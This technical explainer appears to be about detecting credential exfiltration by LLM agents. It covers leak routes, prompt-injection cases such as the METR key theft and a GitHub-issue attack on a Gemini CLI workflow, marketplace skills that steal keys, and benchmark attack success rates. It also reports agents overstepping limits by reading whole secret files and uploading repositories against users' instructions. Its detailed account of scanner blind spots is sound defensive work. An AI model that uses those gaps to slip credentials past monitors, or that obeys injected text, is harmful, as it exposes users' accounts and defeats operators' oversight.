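# Detecting credential exfiltration by LLM agents: outbound secret scanning, high-entropy token heuristics and encrypted secret storage

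## How agents come to hold credentials and how they leak them

A large language model (LLM) agent is a language model together with the program that lets it call tools, read files and send messages. Most of the systems an agent works with require a credential, which is any value that grants access, such as a password, an access token, a private key or an API key (the string with which a program identifies its account to an online service). Credential exfiltration occurs when someone induces the agent to give up a credential and it reaches a party that should not have it. "Leak" also covers accidental disclosure. Outbound secret scanning is meant to catch both by searching whatever leaves the agent's machine for text that matches a known credential or looks like a credential. Encrypted storage keeps credentials unreadable until a call needs them. How well either defence works depends on where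 an agent's credentials are stored and how many ways they can leave the machine.

The model only reads and writes text. When a task requires an action, the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as make a web request or run a shell command. The surrounding program carries out the call and returns the result as text. That result is added to the context window, which is the text the model can consider at one time. The window also holds the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any files the agent has opened. If the model runs on a provider's servers, as it does for most commercial coding agents, the program sends this text to the provider again at each step.

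Nothing in the context window reliably separates orders from material. Prompt injection exploits this: an attacker writes instructions, either to the agent directly or in a web page, document or tool result that the agent will read, and the model follows them. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, write that no published defence fully prevents it. (Their employer, Corvic AI, sells a credential vault, so they have an interest in the conclusion, though few researchers would dispute it.)

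Most of an agent's network traffic is encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind "https" web addresses, so only the two ends of a connection can read its content. A proxy, which is a program that relays network traffic for another program, can read what an agent sends over TLS only if it is one of those two ends.

### One key's path into the context window

Many developers keep a project's API keys in a configuration file named .env. When the developer starts the agent, a loader typically copies the keys into environment variables, which are named values that a running program normally passes on to the programs it starts. The agent's shell and most scripts the agent runs can then read the keys, whether or not they need them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) uses the security term "ambient authority" for this, meaning that an add-on inherits all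 the privileges of the process that runs it, without anyone granting it access to each credential.

Suppose the agent now runs a script that prints its settings, including the key, to help with debugging. The agent program appends the output to the context window and sends it to the model provider at the next step, although nobody decided to show the key to the model. From then on, the model can copy the key into anything it writes.

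Users paste keys straight into the prompt. The *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 sessions with a security-testing agent. In its typical leak, a user pastes part of a .env file with a brief instruction to carry on, and the agent uses the credential in its next tool call. Developers also write live keys into the instruction files that coding agents read to learn a project's rules. The security vendor Radware reports in *The New .env* that it found such files in hundreds of public projects.

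Agents also hold credentials for the outside tools they connect to. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to external services, each through a small program called an MCP server. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on static keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a scheme in which a service issues tokens of limited scope. Anyone who obtains a static key can use it from any machine until someone revokes it.

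The same key also tends to exist in several copies. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes data that the Shai-Hulud 2 malware collected from 6,943 compromised machines, more than half of them automated build servers. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, counted 33,185 distinct credentials, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working credential was in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, build outputs and tool caches. Deleting the .env file would leave the other copies within the agent's reach.

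### The exits

A key that sits only in the environment can leave through any program the agent starts, without the model ever reading it. Once the key is in the context window, it can leave in the model's own output as well. A defender has to account for these routes:

- Calls to the model provider. *SlotGuard* (2026), a proposal for masking private values before they reach the provider, lists prompts, shell output, process listings and file contents among the things that enter the transcript. Its threat model assumes a provider that answers correctly but may keep what it receives.
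- Web requests by tools and scripts, including requests to MCP servers. The key can sit in the address, in a header or in the body.
- Name lookups. Before a program connects to a host, it usually sends the host's name to a name server, and that name can itself carry data.
- Chat replies, e-mails, issue comments and messages to other agents.
- Commits, pull requests and any other code the agent writes.
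- Images and attachments. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* describes coding agents that put private screenshots in public repositories so that reviewers could see them. The article concerns screenshots and not credentials, but a scanner that reads only text would miss a key in a picture.
- Uploads by the agent program itself. According to an AI-generated summary in an incident database, OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets* (2026), xAI's coding tool copied whole repositories, with their histories and unredacted credentials, to cloud storage even when users had told it to leave certain files alone.
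- Copies on disk that leave later. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) notes that the session files of agents can contain credentials from prompts and commands, and some agents save a password inside a command that the user once approved. Kenney and colleagues add execution logs, memory stores and error messages.

The last group is easy to overlook because nothing crosses the network when the agent writes the copy. The copy can leave the machine months later through a backup, a synchronised folder or an intruder, when the agent is no longer running and its outbound scanner has nothing to inspect.

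### Accidents

TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports a case that the security company NordLayer found with its monitoring product AI Scout. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a GitLab access token in an environment configuration file, which also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant needed only one value, but in 10 sessions over three weeks it read the whole file and sent the contents to an external AI service.

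The assistant then encountered a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, so it retrieved all the machine's environment variables instead, which exposed more passwords. It wrote "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output" only after this, and recommended that the engineer replace the credentials and cancel the old ones, which is known as rotating them. The account comes from a vendor that has a product to sell, and it has not been independently confirmed, but the behavior it describes is ordinary. The agent followed its instructions, and the secrets left the machine in a routine call to the model provider. Checks for unfamiliar destinations would probably have allowed that call, since the assistant needs the connection to work.

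Commits are the best-measured route for accidental leaks because anyone can examine the public ones. GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new credentials in public GitHub commits made in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Most of these have no connection with agents, but GitGuardian also found that 3.2% of commits co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Code contained a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits.

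That ratio did not hold all year. Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 credentials per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, which was effectively the human level. (These monthly figures are not quite consistent with the 3.2% for the whole year, which is higher than the worst month.) From April onward, Claude Code's commits also averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, though that gap had closed by the end of the year. Longer commits have more room for a stray key, so a rate per line might show a much smaller difference. GitGuardian warns against treating the higher leak rate as a simple failure of the tool, because a developer still decides what to accept and push. As a detection company, GitGuardian also has a commercial interest in large totals, and a match in a commit does not prove that the credential worked. In MCP configuration files, it found 24,008 distinct credentials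 and could verify 2,117 of them as valid.

### Induced leaks

The clearest documented case happened to METR, which evaluates AI models. In March 2026, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, behind a dashboard that was meant to require a Google login (METR, 2026). A fail-open flaw in the dashboard's code silently disabled the login check, so anyone could get in, and the server stayed open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested language models or agents.

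The attacker then asked an agent for its model provider's API key. The attacker also planted another login on the server for later use, and over three weeks used the key to consume model credits. METR values the credits at about $600,000, although the model's developer had provided them for free. The key gave access only to publicly available models, and METR believes no sensitive information was lost.

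METR gives several reasons why theft on that scale went unnoticed for three weeks. Its staff were used to very heavy usage and to spurious rate-limit errors, and the internal dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users. Nobody was paying for the credits, so no bill arrived, and keys of that kind could not be given a spending limit. Usage monitoring is the usual backstop when a credential leaks, but it was weakest for the key that leaked here. A check on the agent's answer could have caught the leak earlier, but METR's account mentions no check on what its agents could send back to a visitor.

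In that case the attacker could talk to the agent, but indirect prompt injection works without direct access. Datadog Security Labs' *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* summarises a finding by Pillar Security that text in a public GitHub issue could reach an automated workflow built on Google's Gemini CLI agent, expose a cloud credential on the machine running the workflow, and give an attacker access to the cloud project behind it. Anyone can file a public issue, and the workflow read it with privileges that the issue's author did not have.

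For someone building a scanner, the practical difference between accidental and induced leaks is the form of the leaked text. There was no reason for the NordLayer assistant to disguise the passwords, so it sent them exactly as they appeared in the file. An attacker who suspects a scanner can ask for the value in an altered form. How well a scanner catches accidental leaks is therefore weak evidence of how well it will catch induced ones.

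### Leaks through agent skills

Both kinds of leak occur in agent skills, which are add-ons that combine written instructions for the model with scripts for the agent to run. Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large open marketplace. A keyword search eliminated 8,343 that never mentioned credentials, and closer analysis of the instructions and code reduced the rest to 3,156 candidates.

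The researchers then ran each candidate in an isolated container with a Claude Code agent and mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and run-time arguments. Every mock credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so that they could trace any disclosure to its origin. They ran each skill three times on an ordinary task and three times with hostile instructions planted in content the skill would read, and recorded network traffic, file writes and printed output. Three reviewers compared the behaviour of the 1,427 suspicious skills with their documentation. They cleared 907 and confirmed 520, or 3.1% of the sample, of which 437 were careless and 83 malicious. The 520 skills contained 1,708 separate issues.

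| Pattern | Where the credential surfaces | Issues | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | Console logs, debug output, API responses | 1,007 | 352 |
| Hardcoded credentials | Source code, documentation, configuration files | 249 | 107 |
| Insecure storage | Command-line arguments, process parameters, web addresses | 110 | 77 |
| Artifact leakage | Shell history, temporary files, caches | 5 | 5 |
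| Malicious patterns (six) | Backdoors, theft of keys, transfers to attackers | 337 | 83 |

Some skills fall under several of the careless patterns. Printed and logged values make up 73.5% of the 1,371 careless issues, because a print statement that was harmless on the developer's own screen discloses the credential once an agent program feeds the output to a model. Of the 520 skills, 394 leaked credentials through printed output, 97 through files, and 68 by sending them to an attacker's address.

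How often this happens in normal use is less certain than the study's abstract suggests. The abstract describes 89.6% of the leaked credentials as immediately exploitable, but that figure is a share of skills (466 of 520), which according to the text leak during normal execution. In the study's own test profiles, only 283 of the 520 skills, a little over half, leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237, all from the 437 careless skills, leaked under planted instructions but in at most one ordinary run, so their leaks depended mostly on an attacker's text.

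A leaked credential remains usable until someone revokes it, even if developers delete it from the source. After developers had removed hardcoded credentials from their repositories, Chen and colleagues still found the same values in more than 50 independent copies. GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that over 64% still worked in January 2026.

Detectors built for source code cover a minority of these cases. They search a repository for strings that look like keys, which suits the 107 of 520 skills whose leak was in the code alone. In another 397, the reviewers had to read the instructions and the code together to find the leak, and in the remaining 16 it was entirely in the instructions. A repository search cannot find the token in a skill that prints one, because the code contains only a variable name and the value is filled in on the user's machine when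 the skill runs. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend that agent programs remove recognisable credentials from printed output, where the actual value is present as text, before that output enters the context window.

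## Choosing where to scan outbound traffic

Removing credentials from printed output, as Chen and colleagues recommend, prevents that output from carrying them into the context window. Outbound scanning checks for credentials in what the agent sends. A developer can place the scanner at several points between the model and the network, but it can only examine text that passes that point in readable form. A scanner close to the model receives plain text but misses anything that scripts send on their own. Nearly all traffic passes a scanner at the edge of the machine, but most of it is encrypted.

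### Filters on chat replies

The simplest place to scan is where the agent program sends the model's answer to the user. The program already holds the answer as plain text, so a filter there needs no certificates or network changes. It covers leaks like METR's but doesn't scan anything that leaves by another route.

ZeroClaw, an open-source agent used through chat services such as Telegram, has a filter of this kind. Polymech's *security* (2026) mirrors the code change of 28 February 2026 that made the filter configurable. According to the configuration reference in that change, the filter covers "channel replies", where a channel is a connection to a chat service. Scanning is on by default. The change also applied the operator's settings to answers sent through ZeroClaw's gateway and over WebSocket connections. Both had previously used fixed defaults, so operators who chose the strict setting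 got a weaker one there without being told.

The filter adds some delay. Models produce a reply piece by piece, and a credential can span two pieces, so scanning each piece alone could miss it. On its OpenAI-compatible interface, ZeroClaw therefore holds back a streamed reply until it has scanned the text, and the user can't watch the answer appear as the model generates it.

*The security model*, part of ZeroClaw's later documentation, still describes the detector as scanning "outbound messages". It says the detector blocks messages that match, although the February default was to mask the credential and deliver the rest. ZeroClaw's *Module leak_detector* gives the purpose as preventing accidental exfiltration. Web requests fall under other controls. A sandbox cuts off network access that a tool does not need. In the reference for version 0.1.7, the web request tool is disabled by default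 and limited to domains that the operator lists. These controls restrict a request's destination but not its contents.

New outbound routes also keep appearing. The June 2026 release notes in Releasebot's *ZeroClaw Release Notes* (2026) list tools that upload files over HTTP and make authenticated web requests. A message filter covers such tools only if someone connects it to each one. The description of the February change recommends doing this for any future outbound route, and lists a remaining risk that someone could induce the model to print credentials from tool output. Even within chat, the Telegram connection used its own patterns to mask its bot token until version 0.8.2 moved it to the shared detector. AgentZero, another agent framework, also applies its leak guard to outbound channel messages.

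A filter inside the agent program can fail without anyone noticing, because the reply still arrives. ZeroClaw's February code falls back to the default settings, with scanning on, if it finds no loaded configuration. That is safer than skipping the scan, but it would replace any stricter settings the operator had chosen.

### Checks before each tool call

An agent program can also pass every tool call to a scanner before carrying it out. The scanner reads what the model wrote into the call, such as a web address, an e-mail or a shell command. ClawWall does this for OpenClaw, an agent program that runs continuously on the user's machine with access to files and accounts. ClawWall's maker claims it checks every outbound call against more than 60 patterns before anything leaves the machine.

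A scanner that checks tool calls can miss credentials sent by a script, because it can inspect the command that starts the script but not the data the script later reads and sends. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) includes 20 test tasks built around this situation. In these tasks, a skill contains a script that looks like an ordinary utility, such as an image generator. The agent runs it with a tool call that contains no credential, and the script then collects environment variables with names like KEY or TOKEN and posts them to an attacker's domain.

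Plug-ins that load into the agent program do not need a tool call. In the same study, malicious plug-ins collected credentials in every test on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw with added isolation, whichever model was in use. Their code ran before the model received any text.

A local check adds little delay compared with the model's response time, but it needs a hook in each agent program. ClawWall runs as a separate service, so the program also needs a rule for what to do when the service does not respond. Letting calls through leaves the agent unprotected during the outage, while refusing them stops the agent from working.

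### Proxies in front of tool servers

A proxy between the agent and its MCP servers reads the arguments the agent sends and the results it receives. It can do this without intercepting an encrypted connection, because the agent connects to the proxy as if it were the server. An MCP proxy can also inspect messages that never reach a network proxy, since many MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it through standard input and output.

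The MCP proxy cannot inspect what a server does with a message after receiving it, or anything the agent sends through its shell. It works with any agent that uses MCP, but the operator has to route every server through it, because messages to a server added directly are not scanned. The proxy delays each message by one local step. If it crashes, only the tools behind it stop working.

### Proxies at the edge of the network

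An egress proxy handles traffic from scripts and plug-ins as well as from the model's tool calls. To load an HTTPS page, a program sends the proxy a request to connect to a named host. A proxy that only relays the connection can record the host name, the port, and the amount and timing of the data. The rest of the URL, the headers and the body stay encrypted. A relay-only proxy is easy to run and adds very little delay.

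A relay can still enforce a list of permitted hosts. In NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), NemoClaw's default list includes GitHub, Telegram, the npm package registry and Anthropic's API. A gateway outside the agent intercepts requests to other hosts, and an operator can approve additions to the list. However, an attacker can also have an account on GitHub or Telegram, so a credential sent to a permitted host may reach the wrong person. A host list would not have stopped the NordLayer leak either.

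The proxy has to decrypt TLS traffic to check its content. Clawpatrol, a gateway that does this, extracts the method, path, headers and body of web requests, and can also apply rules to database and Kubernetes commands. The maker of clawbox claims that its proxy scans both requests and responses for credentials and records every request in an append-only log. Pipelock, another open-source proxy for agents, scans traffic and also separates privileges. The agent's process holds the credentials but has no direct network access, while the proxy has network access but not the agent's credentials.

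KeyClaw covers only the route to the model provider. Its maker describes it as a local proxy that replaces credentials in outgoing prompts with placeholders and restores the real values in the responses. That would address accidents like the NordLayer case. But if the model writes a placeholder into a tool call, the proxy restores the real credential before the agent receives the call, so the agent's other outbound routes still need a scanner.

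### How a proxy opens and scans a request

Suppose a script sends some JSON, a common text format for structured data, to api.example.com.

1. Before the agent starts, the operator creates a certificate authority, which is a key for signing the certificates that prove a server's identity. The operator adds it to the authorities that the agent's programs trust. Some programming languages keep their own list, so this may take several steps.
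2. The script asks the proxy for a connection to api.example.com. The proxy checks the host name against its list and scans it for credentials.
3. The proxy poses as api.example.com, using a certificate for that name that it has signed itself. The script accepts the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection that ends at the proxy.
4. The script sends its request. The proxy decrypts it and holds it back.
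5. The proxy extracts the text. It decodes escaped characters in the address, separates the headers, decompresses the body and pulls the individual values out of the JSON.
6. The scanner applies its rules to each piece and to the undivided text, in case the extraction dropped something.
7. If the scan finds nothing, the proxy looks up the host's address, opens a second encrypted connection, checks the real server's certificate and forwards the request. If the scan finds a credential, the proxy refuses the request or masks the value.
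8. The response returns through the proxy, which can scan it as well.

The script can no longer check the server's certificate itself, so a proxy that skipped the check in step 7 would expose the agent to impostor servers.

Even after decryption, the proxy has to distinguish a leak from normal use. Most authenticated requests send a credential in a header to the service that issued it. A scanner that flags every credential will block ordinary work, so it must check whether each credential belongs with the destination host.

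The proxy still cannot read some traffic. Some programs accept only a specific certificate and reject the proxy's, so operators exempt the hosts these programs connect to from inspection. A Git push sends commits in a compressed format that a scanner built for web text will not unpack, so it is better to check commits before the push. The proxy also cannot decrypt data that a program encrypted before sending it.

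Scanning at a TLS-intercepting proxy adds the most overhead of any position. Every new connection needs a second TLS handshake, and the proxy has to hold each request body until the scan finishes. Uploads need a size limit and a rule for anything above it. The proxy is also an attractive target, because it handles every credential in plain text and anyone who stole its signing key could impersonate any website to the agent.

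### Scan first, look up the name second

A name server normally passes a lookup on until it reaches the server responsible for the host's domain. An attacker who owns the domain can run that server and record every name that arrives. A host name can be up to 253 characters long, enough for most API keys. If the proxy looks up the name before scanning it, a credential in the name can reach the attacker even if the proxy then refuses the request.

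Some proxies look up a host early to check that it isn't on the internal network, or contact the real server to copy details from its certificate. Both steps must wait until the host name has passed the scan. For this reason, Pipelock scans the web address for credentials before it resolves the name.

The agent's programs must not make DNS lookups that bypass scanning. A program configured to use the proxy usually sends it the host name and lets the proxy do the lookup. If a tunnel redirects traffic from a program that isn't configured this way, the program looks up the name itself first, so the tunnel must send those lookups to a name server that scans them.

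### Making the route compulsory

Programs commonly find a proxy through an environment variable such as HTTPS_PROXY, but this is only a convention. Some programs ignore the variable, and an agent with a shell can change it for the programs it starts. A proxy setting therefore helps catch accidental leaks, but it cannot stop an agent that is following an attacker's instructions from bypassing the proxy.

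Network isolation keeps the agent from bypassing the proxy. The operator runs the agent in a container or a Linux network namespace, which gives a group of processes its own network connections, and makes the proxy the only route out. The isolation also has to block protocols that the proxy cannot read, or traffic will leave through them unscanned.

Clawpatrol can route outbound traffic through its gateway in two ways. One command wraps a single agent and the processes it starts, using a namespace on Linux or Apple's NetworkExtension on a Mac. Another sends the whole machine's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Wrapping one agent doesn't affect the owner's other programs, but a background service outside the wrapper can still reach the network directly, which matters if the agent can give that service work. The tunnel covers that service as well, but it also sends the owner's private traffic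 through the gateway.

Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* also relies on the operating system. It uses a sandbox beneath the coding agent's own permission rules and a list of permitted hosts. One failure it is meant to contain is an agent reading a stored login file "to save you a step" when the user only asked for help setting up GitHub access.

With isolation in place, a proxy crash blocks all outbound traffic. The credentials stay on the machine, but the agent also stops because its calls to the model go through the proxy.

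### What each position covers

In this table, "yes" means the scanner gets readable text at that exit, though its rules may still fail to recognise the credential. The two proxy columns on the right assume network isolation.

| Exit | Chat-reply filter | Check before tool calls | MCP proxy | Egress proxy, TLS opened | Egress proxy, host names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model provider | No | No | No | Yes | Host name |
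| Web requests by tools and scripts | No | Text in the call, not a script's own data | MCP messages only | Yes | Host name |
| Name lookups | No | Names written in the call | Names in MCP messages | Yes, if lookups pass through it | Yes, if lookups pass through it |
| Chat replies | Yes | No | No | Yes, if sent over the web | Host name |
| E-mails, comments, messages to other agents | Only if they use the chat route | Yes, if a tool sends them | Yes, if an MCP tool sends them | Yes, if sent over the web | Host name |
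| Commits and pull requests | No | Text in the call | Text in MCP messages | Pull request text; packed commits need unpacking | Host name |
| Images and attachments | No | Not text inside a picture | Not text inside a picture | Not text inside a picture | Host name |
| Uploads by the agent program itself | No | No | No | Yes | Host name |
| Copies on disk | No | Text that a call writes | No | No | No |
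| **Main delay** | Streamed replies wait | One local check per call | One local step per message | Second handshake, held requests | Very little |
| **If the scanner stops** | Replies may go out unscanned | Depends on the program's error rule | MCP tools stop | All traffic stops | All traffic stops |

An egress proxy that decrypts TLS covers the most outbound paths, but scanning closer to the agent is still useful. A check before tool calls can keep a credential out of a commit or file, where a network scanner would have trouble finding it later.

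### Logs that keep what the screen hides

A network scanner, wherever it is placed, can't detect the copies of credentials that an agent program writes to its own disk. Niu and colleagues examined OpenClaw, NemoClaw and SeClaw, a variant of OpenClaw with more security features. All three mask known credential patterns on the console but write the same values unmasked to the gateway's log file, which records each tool call with its full arguments.

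When the agent uses a credential in a tool call, the log keeps a copy that the agent can read later. In ten of the study's tasks, a user asks the agent to read the recent logs and report which tool calls it made. The request looks like ordinary troubleshooting, but the agent's reply can repeat credentials from earlier calls, even if the original task finished long before.

These tasks belong to a benchmark of 406 attacks, 146 of which test whether credentials cross a boundary they should not. The benchmark runs each task in a fresh container with the actual agent program and simulates only the Google services. It plants uniquely marked credentials and searches for them in nine places, including replies, outbound messages, memory, logs and files. A program looks for exact matches to the markers, so the results do not depend on another model's judgment. The tests used OpenClaw 2026.3.12, NemoClaw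 2026.3.11 and SeClaw 0.1.0, and later versions may behave differently.

The study reports these success rates for the 146 cross-boundary attacks:

| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3% | 64.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 66.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5% | 45.9% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 4.8% | 17.1% |

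Niu and colleagues associate SeClaw's output scanning with an attack success rate that is, on average, 12 percentage points lower than OpenClaw's. With three of the five models, however, attacks succeeded more often on SeClaw. SeClaw also differs from OpenClaw in other ways, such as clearing the context between tasks. The researchers did not test its defences separately, so the average drop is weak evidence that the scanner itself helps.

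They attribute some of the worse results to where the credential appears. On OpenClaw, a model sends a notification as free text and can leave the credential out. SeClaw instead uses a structured tool call with a required field for the message body, and the credential appears in that field. A developer who scanned only the free text would have counted this as an improvement.

SeClaw's fuller record of each session created a similar problem in the log tasks. The log kept whatever the model failed to mask, so the outcome depended on the model. On a scale where 1 is fully secure, SeClaw scored 0.03 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.91 with Claude Opus 4.6. The second score conflicts with the paper's statement that every configuration loses most of its score on these tasks.

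The study's main short-term recommendation is to apply OpenClaw's console masking to its log files as well. Similarly, the event that ZeroClaw's February change records for a blocked reply contains only a masked, shortened preview. Cisco AI Defense masks the logs of its DefenseClaw tool by default and tells operators never to turn this off in production. Operators are supposed to file a bug report if the placeholders lack the information they need to investigate an incident.

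## Matching known formats and known values

Wherever the operator places a scanner, it usually identifies credentials with pattern rules. Each rule is a regular expression (a compact description of the text to match) for the published format of one kind of credential. Pattern rules can catch credentials the operator has never seen, such as a key that a user pastes into a chat. The operator also knows which credentials the agent received, so the scanner can search for those exact values.

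### Three formats

Long-term access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) have two parts, an access key ID and a secret access key. Debian's *gitleaks.toml*, a rule file for the open-source scanner Gitleaks, matches the ID with `\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b`, which means the letters AKIA followed by exactly 16 capital letters or digits. The `\b` at each end is a word boundary, a position with a letter, digit or underscore on one side only. The rule misses temporary keys, whose IDs begin with ASIA, according to AWS.

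The ID is also the less sensitive half. Sivakumaran's *A bitwise analysis of AWS access key identifiers* compares it to a username and the secret access key to a password. Newer IDs also encode the AWS account number, so an operator can check whether a flagged key is their own. The secret key is 40 characters long and has no prefix. Trellix's *Amazon Web Services Keys* lists a rule that matches any 40-character run of letters, digits and a few symbols. On its own, this rule also matches every full Git commit hash, because those are 40 characters long too.

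GitHub's older tokens had the same problem, since they were 40 hexadecimal characters. A classic personal access token is now ghp_ followed by 36 letters and digits. GitHub chose the underscore because standard Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text, does not use it. GitHub predicted that the prefix alone would cut the false-positive rate of its secret scanning to 0.5%.

After its prefix, a GitHub token has 30 characters followed by a six-character checksum computed from them. keyhog-scanner, a scanning library, removes the prefix, computes a 32-bit checksum of the first 30 characters, writes it as six letters and digits, and compares it with the end of the token. A made-up string would pass about once in 4.3 billion tries, so the check eliminates placeholders without contacting GitHub. It can't show whether a real token still works. The npm package registry adopted a similar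 prefix and checksum (GitHub, 2021).

The third format, the JSON Web Token (JWT), has many issuers. *JSON Web Token (JWT)* (Jones, 2015) defines it as a string that represents a set of claims, such as a user's identity or the token's expiry time. In a signed JWT, periods separate a header, a payload and a signature, each encoded in a web-safe version of Base64 (Jones, 2015). The first two parts are JSON objects that normally begin with a brace, a quotation mark and a letter, which Base64 turns into "eyJ". gloamy, an open-source agent runtime, therefore looks for two parts that begin with "eyJ" and a third part after another period. A match does not identify the issuer, but the scanner can decode the payload without a key and check whether it names an issuer or shows that the token has expired.

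### When a provider changes its format

A pattern rule can stop working without producing an error. On 27 April 2026, GitHub (2026) began changing the tokens it issues to apps and automated workflows, including workflows that run coding agents. The old tokens were ghs_ followed by 36 letters and digits, while the new ones are ghs_ followed by the app's number, an underscore and a JWT, about 520 characters in total. The second underscore interrupts the run of letters and digits, so a rule that expects 36 of them after ghs_ no longer matches. In May, GitHub (2026) recommended `ghs_[A-Za-z0-9\.\-_]{36,}`, which matches both formats.

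In version 0.1.9, gloamy's GitHub rule still requires 36 consecutive letters and digits. Its JWT rule should catch the new tokens anyway, because it doesn't require a word boundary before `eyJ`. With that requirement, it would miss them, because the underscore before `eyJ` counts as part of a word.

Neither of gloamy's two OpenAI rules matches the newer keys that start with sk-proj-, because both rules exclude hyphens after the initial sk-. Someone has to compare the rules with providers' current formats. A test set with one sample of each format would catch this gap.

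### Boundaries and keywords

Word boundaries stop a rule from matching part of a longer string, such as an encoded file, but they also make it miss real credentials. For *Secrets Story* (2025), the scanning company Semgrep searched GitHub for keys that common boundary and keyword rules would miss, and found hundreds that still worked. Some people had pasted a token into the middle of a word, while other tokens followed terminal colour codes that end in a letter.

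Two of the causes are common in agent traffic. JSON writes a line break as a backslash and the letter n, so a token at the start of a line appears to follow a letter. Web addresses encode a space as %20, so a token after a space appears to follow a zero. Decoding the text before matching fixes both. Semgrep also recommends exact lengths, since a rule for ghp_ followed by exactly 36 characters is specific enough to work without boundaries.

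According to Semgrep, none of the tools it tested detected the GitHub tokens. In *Secrets in Code*, a Semgrep-sponsored article about the same research, DeLancey (2025) writes that few did. Either way, the researchers searched for cases that scanners tend to miss, so the results cannot show how often scanners miss keys in general.

Keywords have two uses. As a prefilter, they save time: Gitleaks' *README.md* explains that the scanner first does a quick search for a word such as AKIA and runs the regular expression only if it finds one. GitLab's *Update Secret Detection .gitleaks.toml to include `keywords` and updated regexes* expects this to speed up scans significantly. Documentation republished by Context7 names the Aho-Corasick algorithm for this step, which finds any number of fixed strings in a single pass. (Gitleaks's author has since released a successor, Betterleaks, that accepts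 the same rules, according to Aikido.)

Keywords can also identify the issuer. DeepSeek's keys and OpenAI's older ones both begin with sk-, so some rules require the word "deepseek" shortly before the key. But developers often call DeepSeek through OpenAI's software library and write the key first and DeepSeek's address after it. A rule that checks only the text before the key misses the key in that case.

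Secret scanners can mistake ordinary identifiers for keys. A UUID is a 128-bit identifier, usually written as 32 hexadecimal digits in five groups. Programs use UUIDs for requests, sessions and database records, so an agent's traffic is full of them, but some services also use them as keys. A LaunchDarkly key is a UUID with only "api-" in front, and Semgrep found that a rule for these keys also matched a web address containing "css-paint-api-" followed by a UUID. Requiring a word boundary before "api" wouldn't prevent this match, because the hyphen there creates one.

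grith's *Secret / credential scanning* describes a tool that checks agents' calls against more than 1,600 patterns and ignores UUIDs, Git hashes and documented sample keys. This prevents many false alarms, but a real key in the form of a plain UUID would presumably pass too.

### Rules that rely on context

Some credentials have no recognisable format for a rule to match. DeLancey's example is a short phrase that a program uses to sign JWTs. Anyone who obtains the phrase can forge tokens. Context rules instead check the name next to a value. gloamy flags "password" if it is followed by an equals sign or colon and at least eight characters, and it has similar rules for "secret" and "token". Such rules can catch ordinary passwords and AWS's secret keys.

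Rules that look for a name such as `password` followed by a value depend heavily on how the text is written. In JSON, which agents usually use for tool calls, a quotation mark separates the name from the colon, as in `"password": "..."`. gloamy's rule misses this form because it requires the colon immediately after the name. Gitleaks' *generic.toml* allows for the quotation mark and up to 20 other characters after the name, but it accepts only letters, digits and four symbols in the value, so it misses many passwords with other punctuation. It also sets a minimum entropy, a measure of how evenly a string's characters are spread.

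gloamy's rule for AWS secret keys has a more serious flaw. It matches the name only in lower case, while the environment variable, which developers often set in a .env file, is AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY. If an agent repeats both halves of an AWS key from a .env file, gloamy masks the ID and leaves the secret key readable. Making the rule ignore case would fix this. An operator who blocks the whole message after any match would have stopped this leak, but masking removes only the text that a rule matched.

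Context rules also flag code that contains no credential. The text `token=process.env.GITHUB_TOKEN` matches gloamy's token rule, even though it only names the variable that holds the token. grith gives generic matches a lower score in compressed web code and third-party packages, where they are often wrong. DeLancey's signing phrase would also escape most context rules, because the program stores it in a variable called "s".

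### Searching for known values

The agent runtime, the program that starts the agent and gives it credentials, can also give the scanner their exact values. Known-value matching then works for a plain UUID or a signing phrase as well as for a prefixed key. It produces almost no false alarms if the values are long and random. If a password is short, like "postgres", the scanner would flag every message that refers to PostgreSQL by that name, so the operator should replace the password.

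Build systems already use this method to keep credentials out of their logs. Powell (2022) found that GitHub's build service masks a registered value only in log lines written after the registration command runs. An agent runtime that obtains a new token during a session must therefore register it before the agent can use it. GitHub's *Unmasked Secret Exposure* warns that the service does not recognise values derived from registered ones. If someone stores several passwords as one JSON object and a program extracts one of them, that password can appear in the log unmasked. The runtime should register each password separately.

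A search for a secret's exact text also misses encoded copies. CloudBees' *Mask ephemeral secrets in Pipeline build logs* describes how masking fails when a shell adds escape characters or a program converts the value to Base64, and calls masking a "best-effort defense" against accidents.

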